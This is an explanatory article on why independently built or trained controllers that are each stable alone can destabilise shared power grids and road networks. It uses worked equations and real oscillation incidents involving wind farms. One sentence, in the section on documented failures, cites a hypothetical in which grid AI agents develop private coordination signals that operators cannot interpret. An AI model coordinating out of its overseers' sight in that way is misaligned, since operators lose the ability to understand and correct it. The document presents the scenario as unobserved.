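# Instability among independently trained AI controllers on shared physical infrastructure

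## What the problem is and where learned controllers are in use

Electricity grids, road networks and supply chains all depend on controllers, which are devices or programs that measure part of a system and act on it to reach a goal. Examples include a thermostat, the program that holds the voltage steady where a solar farm joins the grid, and the program that sets the speed limit on an overhead motorway sign. Different companies build these controllers and usually test them one at a time. Once installed, they act on the same wires or the same traffic, and each one's actions change what the others measure. Controllers that all passed their individual tests can therefore behave badly together. Engineers have known about this problem in conventional automatic controls for decades. It now has a newer form because some controllers follow rules that came from a training process rather than from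 an engineer.

A solar farm and a battery from different makers can each be stable alone but unstable together when connected at the end of the same power line. For example, each might have a controller that measures the voltage once a second and, for every volt of error, changes the plant's output by enough to move the voltage 1.2 volts the other way. This overcorrects slightly, but when the solar farm is tested alone, an error of 10 volts becomes −2, then +0.4, and soon vanishes. The battery passes the same test. When both are connected, each corrects for the full 10 volts, so together they move the voltage by 24 volts and the error becomes −14. A second later it is +19.6, then about −27, although neither plant has a fault.

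### Loops, gain, delay and damping

A controller and the system it acts on form a *closed loop*, because each action changes the next measurement. *Loop gain* is the ratio of the correction to the deviation that caused it, after one pass around the loop. In the example, it is 1.2 for each plant alone and 2.4 for the pair. A loop is *stable* if it settles after a small disturbance. Here the error changes each second by a factor of one minus the loop gain, so it dies out as long as the gain stays below 2.

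Delay shrinks that margin. If the two controllers worked from readings a second old, the limit would fall from 2 to 1. Even the solar farm alone would then swing more and more widely, because it would still be correcting errors that no longer existed.

*Damping* is the rate at which an oscillation dies out. Power engineers usually express it as a ratio. They replace the grid's equations with linear ones that hold near its present operating point. The solutions include oscillations, called modes, each with a growth rate σ and an angular frequency ω. The damping ratio, in the form that Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, use, is

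ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²).

At a damping ratio of 0.05, each swing reaches about 73% of the height of the one before. At zero the oscillation never dies out, and below zero it grows.

These quantities are all properties of the loop, so testing the controller alone cannot determine them. *LC-Resonance Placement Limits and Damping Recovery in Virtual-Admittance-Based Grid-Forming Inverter Control* (2026) gives an example from one hand-designed inverter controller. An inverter is the power-electronic device that connects solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines to the grid. With one gain set to 0.90, the inverter was stable internally and in its connection to the grid. At 1.75 it remained stable internally, but the connection to the grid became unstable and oscillated near 1.2 kilohertz. Restoring the normal gain stopped the oscillation.

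### How training produces a controller

A *learned controller* is one whose rule for acting, its *policy*, comes from training on data or in simulation. The usual method is reinforcement learning. A program called an agent receives the state of the system, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, training adjusts the policy to make actions with high returns more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number below one that gives earlier rewards more weight.

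Papadopoulos and colleagues trained such an agent on a simulated grid with nine nodes. At each step it could switch a line, change a generator's output or voltage setting, or do nothing. The reward fell with every overloaded line and with the cost of intervening, and rose with the damping ratio of the grid's least-damped mode. They generated 60,000 episodes of 20 steps each, with random changes in load, and set 500 aside for evaluation. The generators had ordinary automatic regulators. The agent was the only learned controller on the grid, so its policy was fitted to those conditions.

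Policies are *independently trained* when separate parties developed them and no party's training environment included the others' controllers. This does not depend on the number of controllers, so even a hundred copies of one policy, trained together, are not independent.

A group of controllers can fail through feedback, where each one's correction disturbs the others, as with the solar farm and the battery. It can also fail through common-mode response, where many units do the same thing at once because they share a signal, a setting or a design. Examples are data centres disconnecting together after one voltage dip, and Dutch batteries and traders following one balancing price. Controllers that keep learning after installation can also destabilise one another, because each is adapting to others whose behaviour is still changing.

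### Grid operation

Most AI in grid control rooms gives advice. The clearest exception is the *Optimizer Autopilot* at Swissgrid, the system operator that keeps Switzerland's grid balanced and secure in real time. The tool activates balancing energy fully automatically, while the operators keep an overview. Balancing energy is the power that makes up the difference between planned and actual supply and demand. The tool at first made recommendations, and sceptical operators hardly used it. According to Swissgrid (2026), a team of interns came into the control centre to increase its use, and the automatic version went into productive operation between January and May 2025.

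It is less clear how much of the autopilot is a learned controller. Swissgrid's *Applied AI and Data* describes machine learning models that forecast how much balancing energy the grid will need. The autopilot may use ordinary optimisation to choose the cheapest offers.

A provincial control centre in East China has made more use of learning, though perhaps without giving its controllers more autonomy. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes reinforcement learning agents running on a server there, which receives a snapshot of the live grid every five minutes. One agent adjusts voltages and another relieves overloaded lines. In the voltage test, the researchers trained an agent on about 6,000 recorded snapshots and tried it on the remaining 3,000 or so. It cleared every violation in at most two rounds of action.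 Because the tests used recorded snapshots, they do not show the agents running the grid unattended.

The Chinese case is also relevant because the learned agents' actions were added to those of an existing automatic voltage control system, a situation close to that of the solar farm and the battery. But the researchers checked each action with a power flow calculation, which gives only the steady state after an action. It leaves out the seconds before the grid settles, so it would not show a swing between the agent and the older system.

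Elsewhere, people still make the final decision. According to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, AI agents at California ISO, which operates most of the state's grid, analyse more than 500 requests for next-day equipment outages in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers have the final say. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the agents, so this is a vendor's account. GridOptions, a tool used by the Dutch and German operator TenneT, also only makes recommendations, according to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*. The European project AI4REALNET (2026) is developing decision support for grids, rail and air traffic on the same principle, with humans remaining accountable.

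NESO, the British system operator, looked at programs that relieve congestion by switching lines and re-routing power. It found partly developed versions in use at 13 operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. Most need a support team to run the simulations and advise the control room. The programs do not necessarily involve learning. NESO estimated that full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years.

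Fully autonomous learned agents for this kind of switching exist in simulation. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports an agent that kept a simulated 14-node grid running for an average of 98.43% of an 8,064-step horizon, compared with 10.5% for a policy of doing nothing. The setting comes from a series of competitions in which agents must keep lines from overloading. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the approaches from those competitions do not assess stability, so an agent can score well and still leave the grid poorly damped. *PowerZooJax* (2026), which presents a newer set of simulated grid tasks, likewise warns that strong results on them do not guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

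### Inverters and energy storage

Makers of inverters and batteries seldom publish their control code, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how many of these devices run learned policies. The little published evidence on learned control of energy equipment at a single site is sobering. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compared a learned controller with a rule-based one on an industrial plant with combined heat and power units and heat storage. Across 90 simulated days, the learned controller was cheaper, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. In a three-day run on the real plant, it was more expensive, at 8.6 cents against 8.3. It also did worse there on security of supply, scoring 3.5 kelvin against 1.1 on a temperature measure where lower is better.

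The trial lasted only three days, so the weather or the load may explain part of the difference. Still, the gains did not fully carry over from simulation to the site, even though the researchers used a calibrated model. The trial involved one learned controller on one site. Adding a second controller from another developer would introduce another possible source of simulation error.

### Traffic signals, vehicles and warehouses

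The best-documented learned controllers in real-world use are on roads. On March 8, 2024, 67 variable speed limit controllers went live on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* that they made about 35 million decisions in the first six months. Every 30 seconds, each controller picks a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour based on local speed and traffic density. The policy's choices took effect up to 98% of the time, and hand-written safety guards overrode the rest. Preliminary data showed a 26% lower crash rate than the year before, but this comparison cannot exclude other causes.

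All 67 controllers run the same policy, so they are not independently trained. The researchers trained that policy with eight agents together on a simulated seven-mile stretch. Each controller also receives the speed limit that its downstream neighbour intends to post, and a filter removes any choice that would make drivers slow by more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. The Nashville system is therefore good evidence that many learned controllers can share a road when one team designs them to cooperate, but it has little bearing on how controllers behave when neighbouring signs belong to different organisations.

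Learned traffic-signal controllers are rarer in the field. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, describe a small language model that now manages signals affecting over 55,000 drivers a day. It was trained partly on expert decisions and partly in a traffic simulator. They report that queues shortened by more than 5% and that the workload halved for operators, who evidently still help with planning and handling incidents. Here too a single developer supplies the model for every junction, and neighbouring junctions exchange messages.

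"Adaptive" signals are more common, but the word does not mean that the control rule is learned. The Hong Kong Transport Department's *REAL-TIME ADAPTIVE TRAFFIC SIGNAL SYSTEM* runs at eight linked junctions, where it has cut average delay by roughly 5% to 10%. The department planned to add about 50 separate junctions in phases from 2026. The system could work with or without a trained policy. Simulated gains tend to be larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11–32% less delay at one modelled intersection. It lists simplified signal timings and too little testing under changing demand among the obstacles to field use.

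Driverless taxis and warehouse robots are commercial products, and retailers buy software that forecasts demand with trained models and orders stock accordingly. The makers of these systems disclose only part of how they developed the control rules. A single company normally develops and runs the whole system within one fleet or one warehouse. Independently trained controllers interact where separate systems meet, such as when two taxi fleets share a street or a retailer's ordering program interacts with a supplier's.

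### The nearest documented failures

It is not known whether interactions among independently trained controllers have already caused an infrastructure failure. The deployments above offer few opportunities for such interactions, since each has one operator and, in most cases, one developer. If a failure did occur, the incident record might not reveal the cause. Utilities already use AI for maintenance planning and demand forecasting, but an expert cited in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done and why. The literature on this problem in AI systems consists largely of scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), for instance, describes a future grid where agents develop private signals to coordinate with one another, operators cannot interpret them, and an unforeseen disturbance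 spreads into a blackout. This sequence is conceivable, but no one has observed it.

The instability events so far have involved conventional controls or human operators. One of the most recent occurred on April 6, 2026, in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of eastern North America. One line was already out of service when a 500-kilovolt line was disconnected for work on a switch. This left several solar plants on a weak part of the grid, where voltage changes a lot when a plant changes its output. Voltage and reactive power (the part of the power flow that supports voltage) began to swing over a wide area, about once every four and a half seconds. The swings died out when the 500-kilovolt line returned to service.

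According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), initial analysis indicates that the interaction between the solar plants' controllers and the neighbouring system may have become unstable while the line was out. The analysis does not single out two controllers or suggest that any of them was learned. The blackout of Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 is less closely related. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite the official investigation's finding that operators' measures against poorly damped oscillations contributed to the fast rise in voltage that followed.

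High-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links carry bulk power between converter stations. According to *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Vendor, Multi-Terminal HVDC Systems* (2021), when several makers' converters are to share one network, the system operator or owner usually has to assess the stability of the whole network with the suppliers before the converters are connected, commonly by detailed simulation.

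## How controllers that are stable alone become unstable together

The solar farm and the battery failed together because each of them corrected the same voltage error in full. The same arithmetic covers any number of controllers. Let x(t) be the deviation of a shared quantity, such as the voltage on a line, from its target at step t. If N controllers each remove a fraction k of the deviation per step, then

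x(t+1) = (1 − Nk) x(t).

Here Nk is the loop gain, which has to stay below 2. With k = 0.8, a single controller multiplies the deviation by 0.2 at each step, so a deviation of 10 volts shrinks to 2 and then 0.4. Two controllers give a factor of −0.6, so the deviation overshoots zero, going from 10 to −6 to 3.6, but still settles. A third controller makes the factor −1.4, the same as for the solar farm and the battery, and the swings grow.

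The third controller is identical to the first two, so it would pass any test they passed. Removing any one of the three would stop the oscillation, so the third is no more the cause than the other two.

Gentler controllers raise the limit on how many can connect but don't remove it. With k = 0.1, the line is stable with 19 controllers and at the edge of instability with 20. A developer therefore cannot choose a safe k without knowing how many others will connect. Correction is fastest when Nk = 1, so a developer who assumes that N is 1 has good reason to choose a k close to 1.

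The developer does not fully control k either. It is the amount the controller changes its plant's output for each volt of error, multiplied by the amount the voltage moves for each unit of output. The second number depends on the grid. Suppose two controllers with k = 0.8 share a line, so that Nk is 1.6, and an outage elsewhere weakens the grid until the voltage moves 50% further for each unit of output. Nk rises to 2.4 and the factor becomes −1.4, the same as if a third controller had been added, even though neither controller's settings have changed. The solar plants that swung in the Eastern Interconnection in April 2026 were on a grid weakened by line outages, although a one-line equation is far too simple to explain that event.

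All of this holds however the controllers got their rules. For a learned controller, k is the slope of its policy near the operating point. Its developer may never have set that slope directly, and it may differ between operating points.

In *Stability of Interconnected DC Converters*, Cezar, Rajagopal and Zhang (2015) proved a related result for hand-designed power converters that feed constant-power loads, such as computer power supplies. When the voltage falls, such a load draws more current to keep its power constant, which lowers the voltage further. This effect, called negative resistance, also matters in wind farms. Feedback can reduce it in a single converter. In a simulation of a 1-kilowatt unit, feedback cut voltage swings from about 60 volts to 0.2 volts.

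Instability returns when converters share a line. Cezar and colleagues showed that if two such converters each use any linear feedback based only on their own measurements, some line resistance will make the pair unstable. If the feedback and the resistance stay fixed, adding enough converters also causes instability. Adding a large enough capacitor at each converter's input stabilised a pair at every line resistance. The more popular fix, a resistor across the output, would waste at least half of the power.

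### The effect of old measurements

If the controllers act on readings that are one step old, the equation becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − K x(t−1),

where K is the total gain of all the controllers. To solve it, try x(t) = λᵗ. This gives λ² − λ + K = 0, so

λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4K)) / 2.

For K between 0 and ¼, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the deviation dies out without oscillating. For K above ¼, the roots are a complex pair, so the deviation oscillates. Each root then has magnitude √K, because their product is K, and the oscillation dies out only if K is below 1. The loop is therefore stable for K between 0 and 1.

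If two controllers each have a gain of 0.6, either one alone multiplies the size of the oscillation by √0.6 ≈ 0.775 at each step, so it shrinks by about 23% per step. Together they have a combined gain of K = 1.2, and √1.2 ≈ 1.095, so the oscillation grows by about 9.5% per step. The oscillation turns through an angle θ at each step, where cos θ = 1/(2√K) ≈ 0.456. This gives θ ≈ 62.8°, so a full cycle takes 360/62.8 ≈ 5.7 steps. Starting from a steady error of 10 volts, the errors over the next eight steps are −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1 and −25.5 volts.

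With fresh readings, the same pair would have multiplied the error by −0.2 at each step and settled almost at once. The 5.7-step period is also little help in finding the cause, because it matches no setting in either controller, and either one alone would swing with a period of about 7.2 steps.

Longer delays tighten the limit further. With readings d steps old, the loop is stable if and only if K lies between 0 and 2 cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Matsunaga quotes this condition in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*. It goes back to a population biology paper by Levin and May (1976), *A note on difference-delay equations*. The table applies the condition to controllers with a gain of 0.1 each.

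| Age of readings (steps) | Total gain must stay below | Most controllers of gain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 19 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1 |

Delay can come from organisations as well as from instruments. In *Grid Structure Loops*, Taft uses the term "latency stacking" for the delay that builds up when instructions pass through several companies. Taft's main example is aggregators, which manage many customers' batteries, solar panels and flexible appliances and offer them to wholesale markets. Arrangements that update once a day may be too slow for the feedback loop to matter, but Taft reports that prices oscillated in field trials that updated every 15 minutes or faster.

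### Two quantities that disturb each other

Controllers can also interfere when each regulates a different quantity. Taft describes aggregators with overlapping territories whose actions affect one another through the wires, although nobody designed a link between them.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the deviations of two such quantities. Each controller pushes its own deviation down at a rate equal to the deviation, and as a side effect pushes the other quantity up at c times that rate:

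dx₁/dt = −x₁ + c x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + c x₁

If both deviations equal 1, each controller removes 1 per unit of time and its neighbour puts back c. Adding the two equations shows that the sum x₁ + x₂ changes at a rate of (−1 + c) times itself. Subtracting them shows that the difference changes at a rate of (−1 − c) times itself. The factors −1 + c and −1 − c are the eigenvalues of the system. The difference always dies out, but the sum grows once c exceeds 1. At c = 1.2, it grows by about 22% per unit of time. The growth does not oscillate, because both controllers keep pushing harder and each adds to the other's deviation.

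Now switch off the second controller and test the first. The term c x₂ came from the second controller's effort, so it disappears. What remains is dx₁/dt = −x₁, with an eigenvalue of −1 whether c is 0.1 or 10. Testing the second loop alone gives the same result. The reason is visible in the equation for the eigenvalues of the pair,

(λ + 1)² − c² = 0.

The coupling appears only as c², the product of one side effect in each direction. Switching off either controller removes one of the two factors, so the whole term vanishes. A careful tester could still measure c by watching x₂ drift while the first controller runs, but this would mean measuring a quantity that someone else is responsible for.

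Skogestad and Postlethwaite's textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives an example of a feedback loop made only of side effects. One author's office is in Britain and the other's is in Norway, and each office's heater responds to the thermometer in the other office. Neither heater affects the temperature that controls it, so either controller alone has no feedback. Together, the two controllers form a single loop through both offices. With suitable tuning, including a reversed sign in one controller, this loop keeps both rooms at the right temperature, though it controls them poorly.

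*Weak Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (Sadamoto, Sandberg and colleagues, 2015) proves that if two linear subsystems affect each other, some pair of controllers that are each stable locally will destabilise the whole system. The result holds for subsystems with single input and output signals, under mild technical conditions. The paper is concerned with attackers who alter controllers without upsetting the local loops, but the theorem applies equally to developers who test their own controllers in isolation.

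Many pairs are still stable together, as in the example at c = 0.5. But the theorem implies that checking that each controller is stable alone is not enough to guarantee this. Conditions that allow controllers to be checked separately, such as the small-gain condition and passivity, therefore require more of each one.

### Early measures of interaction

Chemical plants met this problem early, because a distillation column or a boiler has many valves and many measurements that affect one another. Bristol (1966), in *On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control*, proposed what *A New Measure of Process Interaction in Time Domain Dynamics* (2013) calls the first formal tool for analysing such plants. Bristol, who worked at the Foxboro Company, compared two numbers: the effect of an action on a quantity when all the other loops are off, and its effect when the other loops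 hold their own quantities perfectly steady. Their ratio is the *relative gain*, and the table of ratios for every action and quantity is the relative gain array. For two loops, where gᵢⱼ is the effect of action j on quantity i, the relative gain of the first is

1 / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁ / (g₁₁g₂₂)).

A relative gain of 1 means closing the other loop doesn't change the effect of the controller's action. Between 0 and 1, the other loop strengthens that effect, and above 1 it weakens it. A negative value means the other loop reverses the effect, so the controller pushes the wrong way. In the example with two quantities, the relative gain is 1/(1 − c²). It is 1.33 at c = 0.5 and 5.3 at c = 0.9, and it turns negative exactly where the instability begins.

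*Interaction*, a textbook chapter on common industrial controllers, analyses a pair of loops with a relative gain of −1. The first loop performs well while the second is off. As the engineer raises the second loop's gain, the first becomes sluggish, then unstable when that gain passes 1. (The chapter's text calls a gain of 0.8 unstable, but its equations put the limit at 1.) Swapping the two controllers, so that each regulates the quantity the other had, changes the relative gain to 2 and greatly reduces the interference. A plant with one owner can make that swap, but two neighbouring solar farms with different owners usually cannot.

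Engineers used the relative gain array for years based on experience before Grosdidier (1986), in a Caltech thesis, derived rigorous links between it and stability. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives one theorem from this line of work. It applies to stable plants whose controllers have integral action, meaning that the correction keeps building for as long as an error lasts. If a loop has a negative relative gain at steady state, then at least one of these is true: the whole system is unstable, that loop is unstable by itself, or the system becomes unstable when that loop is switched off. In the last case, the plant may run well until someone takes that loop's controller out for maintenance.

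A good relative gain is weaker evidence of stability than a bad one is of instability. The same textbook describes a system of four loops that is unstable as a whole, even though each loop is stable alone and has a relative gain of exactly 1. Calculating the relative gain array also requires the gains between all the loops, which separate developers rarely have.

Parts of a large system come and go while it runs, so stability in one arrangement is not enough. In *Stability of Large-Scale Systems under Structural Perturbations*, Siljak (1972) called a system *connectively stable* if it remains stable as its parts connect and disconnect. In the version in Siljak's *Large-Scale Systems*, the strength of each link may vary over time anywhere between zero and full strength.

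The test uses a lower bound on how fast each part settles alone and an upper bound on the strength of each link. These bounds go into a matrix, and the whole system is stable if a series of determinants taken from the matrix are all positive. For the two quantities above, the conditions are 1 > 0 and 1 − c² > 0, so the test correctly requires c to be below 1. It also works for nonlinear links, provided they stay within their bounds.

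*Connectivity and Stability in Ecological and Energy Systems* (Casti, 1975) applied the idea to predator-prey and energy demand models. *A Connectively Stable and Robust DAPI Control Scheme for Islanded Networks* (2025) used it to tune hand-designed controllers in microgrids, which are small local grids that can disconnect from their neighbours and reconnect.

The test uses the size of each link and ignores its sign, so it rejects some stable systems. If the side effects in the example were 2 in one direction and −2 in the other, the eigenvalues would be −1 ± 2i and the swings would die out, but the system would fail the test. The guarantee also covers only the parts the analyst included at the start. Two controllers with k = 0.8 on one line are stable in every combination of on and off, but that does not guarantee stability if a third is added. *Scalable robustness of interconnected systems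 subject to structural changes* (2020) addresses the harder case in which subsystems join an existing network.

### Remedies and when they fail

The best-established remedy is to run the loops at very different speeds, so that the slow loop acts on a system in which the fast one has already settled. Power grids rely on this separation. Generators' primary control responds within seconds, while automatic generation control, which corrects the remaining imbalance in each area, works over minutes. *Diagonal Stability of Systems with Rank-1 Interconnections* (2021) proved that, with this separation, a grid model is stable for every positive value of the factor that sets how strongly each area responds to frequency.

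How much separation is enough depends on the coupling. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) recommends that lower-level loops be at least five times faster than those above them. *Multivariable Feedback Control* has a strongly coupled example, with side effects of −1 and 5, for which five is not nearly enough. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the response times of the two loops alone, the damping ratio of the pair is

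ζ = (τ₁ + τ₂) / (2√(τ₁τ₂)) × 1/√6.

The first fraction is smallest when the two times are equal, so damping is weakest when the loops run at the same speed. The damping ratio is then 0.41. Making one loop five times slower raises it only to 0.55, and the oscillation persists until one loop is about 22 times slower than the other.

Separating the controllers' speeds does not stabilize the runaway pair. With response times τ₁ and τ₂, its eigenvalues satisfy (τ₁λ + 1)(τ₂λ + 1) = c², which has a positive root whenever c exceeds 1, whatever the speeds. Separation can also shrink during operation. In the hand-designed controllers of *DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Distributed Control* (2026), the inner loop's speed changes when voltages reach their limits, so the designer must widen the separation, which makes the system slower to reach its steady state. Someone also has to assign the speeds,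 and developers who work independently and each want a fast response are likely to end up with similar ones.

Differences in gain between controllers do not make a single shared quantity more stable, because only the total gain matters. Three controllers with gains of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 fail in exactly the same way as three with gains of 0.8. Differences in timing help more. If three controllers with gains of 0.8 take turns, each acting on a fresh reading, a full round leaves only 0.2³ = 0.008 of the deviation. If the readings are two steps old, however, the gain must stay below 0.62 for stability, so the same controllers produce a growing oscillation even when they take turns.

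A *deadband* is a range around the target in which a controller takes no action. It keeps small errors from starting an oscillation but leaves them uncorrected. Suppose each of the three controllers with gain 0.8 has a deadband of 1 volt on either side of the target and corrects only the part of a deviation that lies outside it. A deviation of 5 volts becomes −4.6, then about 4, and keeps shrinking until it falls inside the band. A deviation of 6 volts swings between 6 and −6 indefinitely. A deviation of 10 volts becomes −11.6 and keeps growing. The system therefore settles unless a disturbance pushes it 6 volts or more from the target, which may never happen in routine operation.

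### What linear analysis leaves out

A linear analysis around the target would miss that threshold, because it describes only small deviations. It also wrongly predicts that an unstable oscillation grows without limit, whereas real equipment saturates. Suppose that each of the three controllers has no deadband but can move the voltage by at most 5 volts per step. A deviation of 1 volt grows by a factor of 1.4 at each step, as before, until the combined correction reaches its limit of 15 volts. From then on, the deviation alternates between about +7.5 and −7.5 volts indefinitely. The linear equation correctly predicts whether the oscillation starts, but the hardware limits determine its size.

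Saturation can also cause instability. A controller at its limit no longer responds to changes in the error, so its loop has effectively stopped working. *Interaction* describes a pair of loops that respond quickly and stably together but become unstable if either one fails. In such a system, when one controller reaches its limit, the other loop can become unstable.

A system can also become unstable by switching between modes that are each stable. Suppose the earlier system with two quantities has two modes. Only the first controller has a side effect in one mode, and only the second does in the other, each with a strength of 3. Influence runs one way in each mode, so each is stable, with both eigenvalues at −1. If the system alternates quickly and spends half its time in each, it behaves as though both side effects were present at half strength. That gives c = 1.5, and the deviations grow.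 Checking each mode separately would miss this instability. Siljak's test catches it because the test uses the upper bound on each link and allows the links to vary over time.

Protective equipment switches too. Cezar and colleagues note that the 60-volt swing in their simulation would never occur in practice, because the loads would shut off first. That would end the oscillation, but the sudden loss of load would disturb everything still connected.

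## Oscillations between wind farms, solar farms and the grid

On real grids, protective equipment often ends an oscillation within seconds, and operators may notice only that a plant has tripped. Engineers have learned about such events mostly from fast recorders and from investigations that took months or years. *Real-World Subsynchronous Oscillation Events in Power Grids* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes 19 cases from 2007 to 2021, gathered for a task force of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. All were subsynchronous oscillations, which are slower than the grid's 50 or 60 hertz, and all involved wind or solar farms. In four cases, wind farms oscillated against capacitors on long power lines. The other 15 arose on weak grids. The controls were conventional ones designed by engineers, so these cases bear on learned controllers only by analogy.

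### Wind farms and series capacitors

Every power line has inductance, and on a long line this limits how much power can flow. Grid owners often cancel part of the inductance by putting capacitors in series with the line. The share they cancel is the *compensation level*. But the capacitors and inductance also pass energy back and forth at a resonant frequency, much as a weight bounces on a spring. If all the inductance were in the line, a compensation level of 50% would make the resonant frequency √0.5, or about 0.7, times the grid's frequency. Resistance in the wires normally damps this oscillation quickly.

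In south-central Minnesota, capacitors cancelled 60% of the inductance of a 54-mile line in an area of fast-growing wind power. Planners had checked for trouble with nearby combustion turbines, found little risk, and assumed the wind turbines were immune. On October 8, 2007, routine switching left a 100-megawatt wind farm connected to the grid only through the capacitors. The current began to oscillate at 9.44 hertz and rose from under 100 amperes to around 1,000 within about 0.3 seconds, damaging parts of the turbines and nearby conductors.

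A larger case followed in South Texas in 2009. Wind farms totalling 680 megawatts joined a line partway along its length, and the capacitors cancelled 50% of the whole line's inductance. A fault then disconnected the section on one side of the wind farms. This left only the section with the capacitors, which cancelled 80% of that section's inductance. Currents of 20 to 30 hertz appeared within 150 milliseconds and damaged both the capacitors and the turbines.

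Both events followed a change in the grid's layout, but in North China, oscillations of 6 to 9 hertz appeared with everything in normal service. Twenty-four wind farms there, with a combined capacity of 4,224 megawatts, sent their power out over lines with four sets of capacitors. Many new farms opened from December 2012, and engineers recorded 58 oscillations over the next year. In a typical one, the swings grew to a certain size and stayed there, as they do when equipment reaches its limits. The oscillations stopped if any one of the four sets went out of service.

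### Negative resistance

All four cases involved *type 3* wind turbines, in which the generator's outer winding connects directly to the grid and a converter, a power-electronic device similar to an inverter, feeds the winding on the rotor. Like a constant-power load, such a machine can have negative resistance at the resonance frequency, which means it adds energy to an oscillating current instead of removing it as an ordinary resistance would.

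Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the rotor turns at 0.75 times the grid frequency, as it might in light wind, and the line resonates at 0.70 times the grid frequency. Current at the resonance frequency creates a magnetic field in the generator that also rotates at 0.70, so the rotor turns faster than this field. An induction machine acts as a motor when its rotor is slower than the field and as a generator when it is faster, so here it delivers power to the oscillation.

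The size of the effect depends on the *slip*, which is the difference between the speeds of the field and the rotor, as a fraction of the field's speed:

slip = (0.70 − 0.75) / 0.70 = 1 − 0.75/0.70 ≈ −0.07.

From the grid's side, a rotor resistance of r₀ appears as r₀ divided by the slip, or about −14r₀. The oscillating current in the loop of line, capacitors and generator changes over time as

e^(−Rt/2L),

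where R is the total resistance of the loop and L its inductance. If the −14r₀ outweighs the ordinary resistance of the line, the transformers and the outer winding, R is negative and the current grows.

Light wind makes the problem worse. At a rotor speed of 0.95, the slip would be −0.36 and the apparent resistance only −2.8r₀. Higher compensation also makes it worse by moving the resonance closer to the rotor's speed. At a rotor speed of 1.0, the survey's figures imply an apparent resistance of about −2.3r₀ at 50% compensation and −6.5r₀ at 75%. This helps explain why the Texas line became dangerous when compensation jumped to 80%.

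The converter's current control adds to the effect. It opposes any departure of the rotor current from its target, which acts on the rest of the circuit like extra rotor resistance. Extra resistance would normally damp the oscillation, but the negative slip reverses its sign. If the control doubled the rotor's effective resistance, the resistance at the grid would be −28r₀ instead of −14r₀. In simulations cited by Cheng and colleagues, a higher gain in this control can worsen the oscillation. NERC's *Sub-Synchronous Interaction* (2011), a notice from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, reports that the turbines' electronic controls contributed negative damping. An engineer who raises the gain to make a turbine follow its current target more closely could therefore improve its results when it is tested alone but make it more dangerous near capacitors.

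The screening in Minnesota was for an older problem, in which current twists a generator's shaft at the shaft's natural frequency. This damaged a shaft at the Mohave power plant in Nevada in 1971. Wind turbine shafts can have natural frequencies as low as 1.8 hertz, which would correspond to currents of about 58 hertz on a 60-hertz grid, far from the recorded frequencies. A common remedy for the newer problem is to add a control loop that makes the converter act like a positive resistance near the resonance frequency.

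### The recurrence in Texas

After 2009, new plants in the area run by ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, had to study the risk of these oscillations. The oscillations returned three times in 2017 on another South Texas line, between Lobo and North Edinburg, even though every wind farm on that line had done the studies. Those studies had found a risk, and the farms had damping controls in service.

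In *Simulation of 2017 Wind Farms into Series Capacitor Sub-Synchronous Oscillation Events*, O'Keefe, Rezaei and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce the 2017 oscillation events using detailed models from the turbine makers. In each event, losing a line section left two wind farms connected only through the series capacitors.

| Date in 2017 | Wind farms | What the recorders showed | What the simulation showed |
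|---|---|---|---|
| August 24, first swing | 3 and 4 | Oscillation persisted until protection bypassed the capacitors | Oscillation slowly died out |
| August 24, about 20 minutes later | 3 and 4 | Oscillation grew once operators reinserted the capacitors, and the farms tripped within a second | Farms tripped in a similar way |
| September 27 | 1 and 2 | Farms tripped within 0.4 seconds | Damping controls worked and the farms stayed on |
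| October 27 | 3 and 4 | Oscillation died out and the farms stayed on | Oscillation persisted and the farms tripped |

The models failed to predict a real failure in September and predicted one in October that did not happen. Cheng and colleagues attribute the recurrence partly to inaccurate models. The designers of the damping controls had also studied each wind farm separately, but O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear whether this contributed. The evidence is not enough to tell, because a study of the farms together, using the same inaccurate models, might also have failed.

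The August and October events involved the same two farms and the same missing line section, but the farms tripped in only one of them. In the simulations, the result depended heavily on how much real and reactive power each farm was producing at the start. A damping control that works on one day can evidently fail on another with the same settings.

The affected turbines came from different makers. *South Texas SSR* (Huang and Gong, 2018) reports that one maker had updated its controllers by March 2018 and a second expected to do so in mid-June. Reproducing the problem and designing an acceptable fix took a year. *South Texas SSO Update* (Huang, 2019) lists 1,338 megawatts of existing plants on the line and about 3,150 more in the connection process, and warns that these additions were creating new stability problems.

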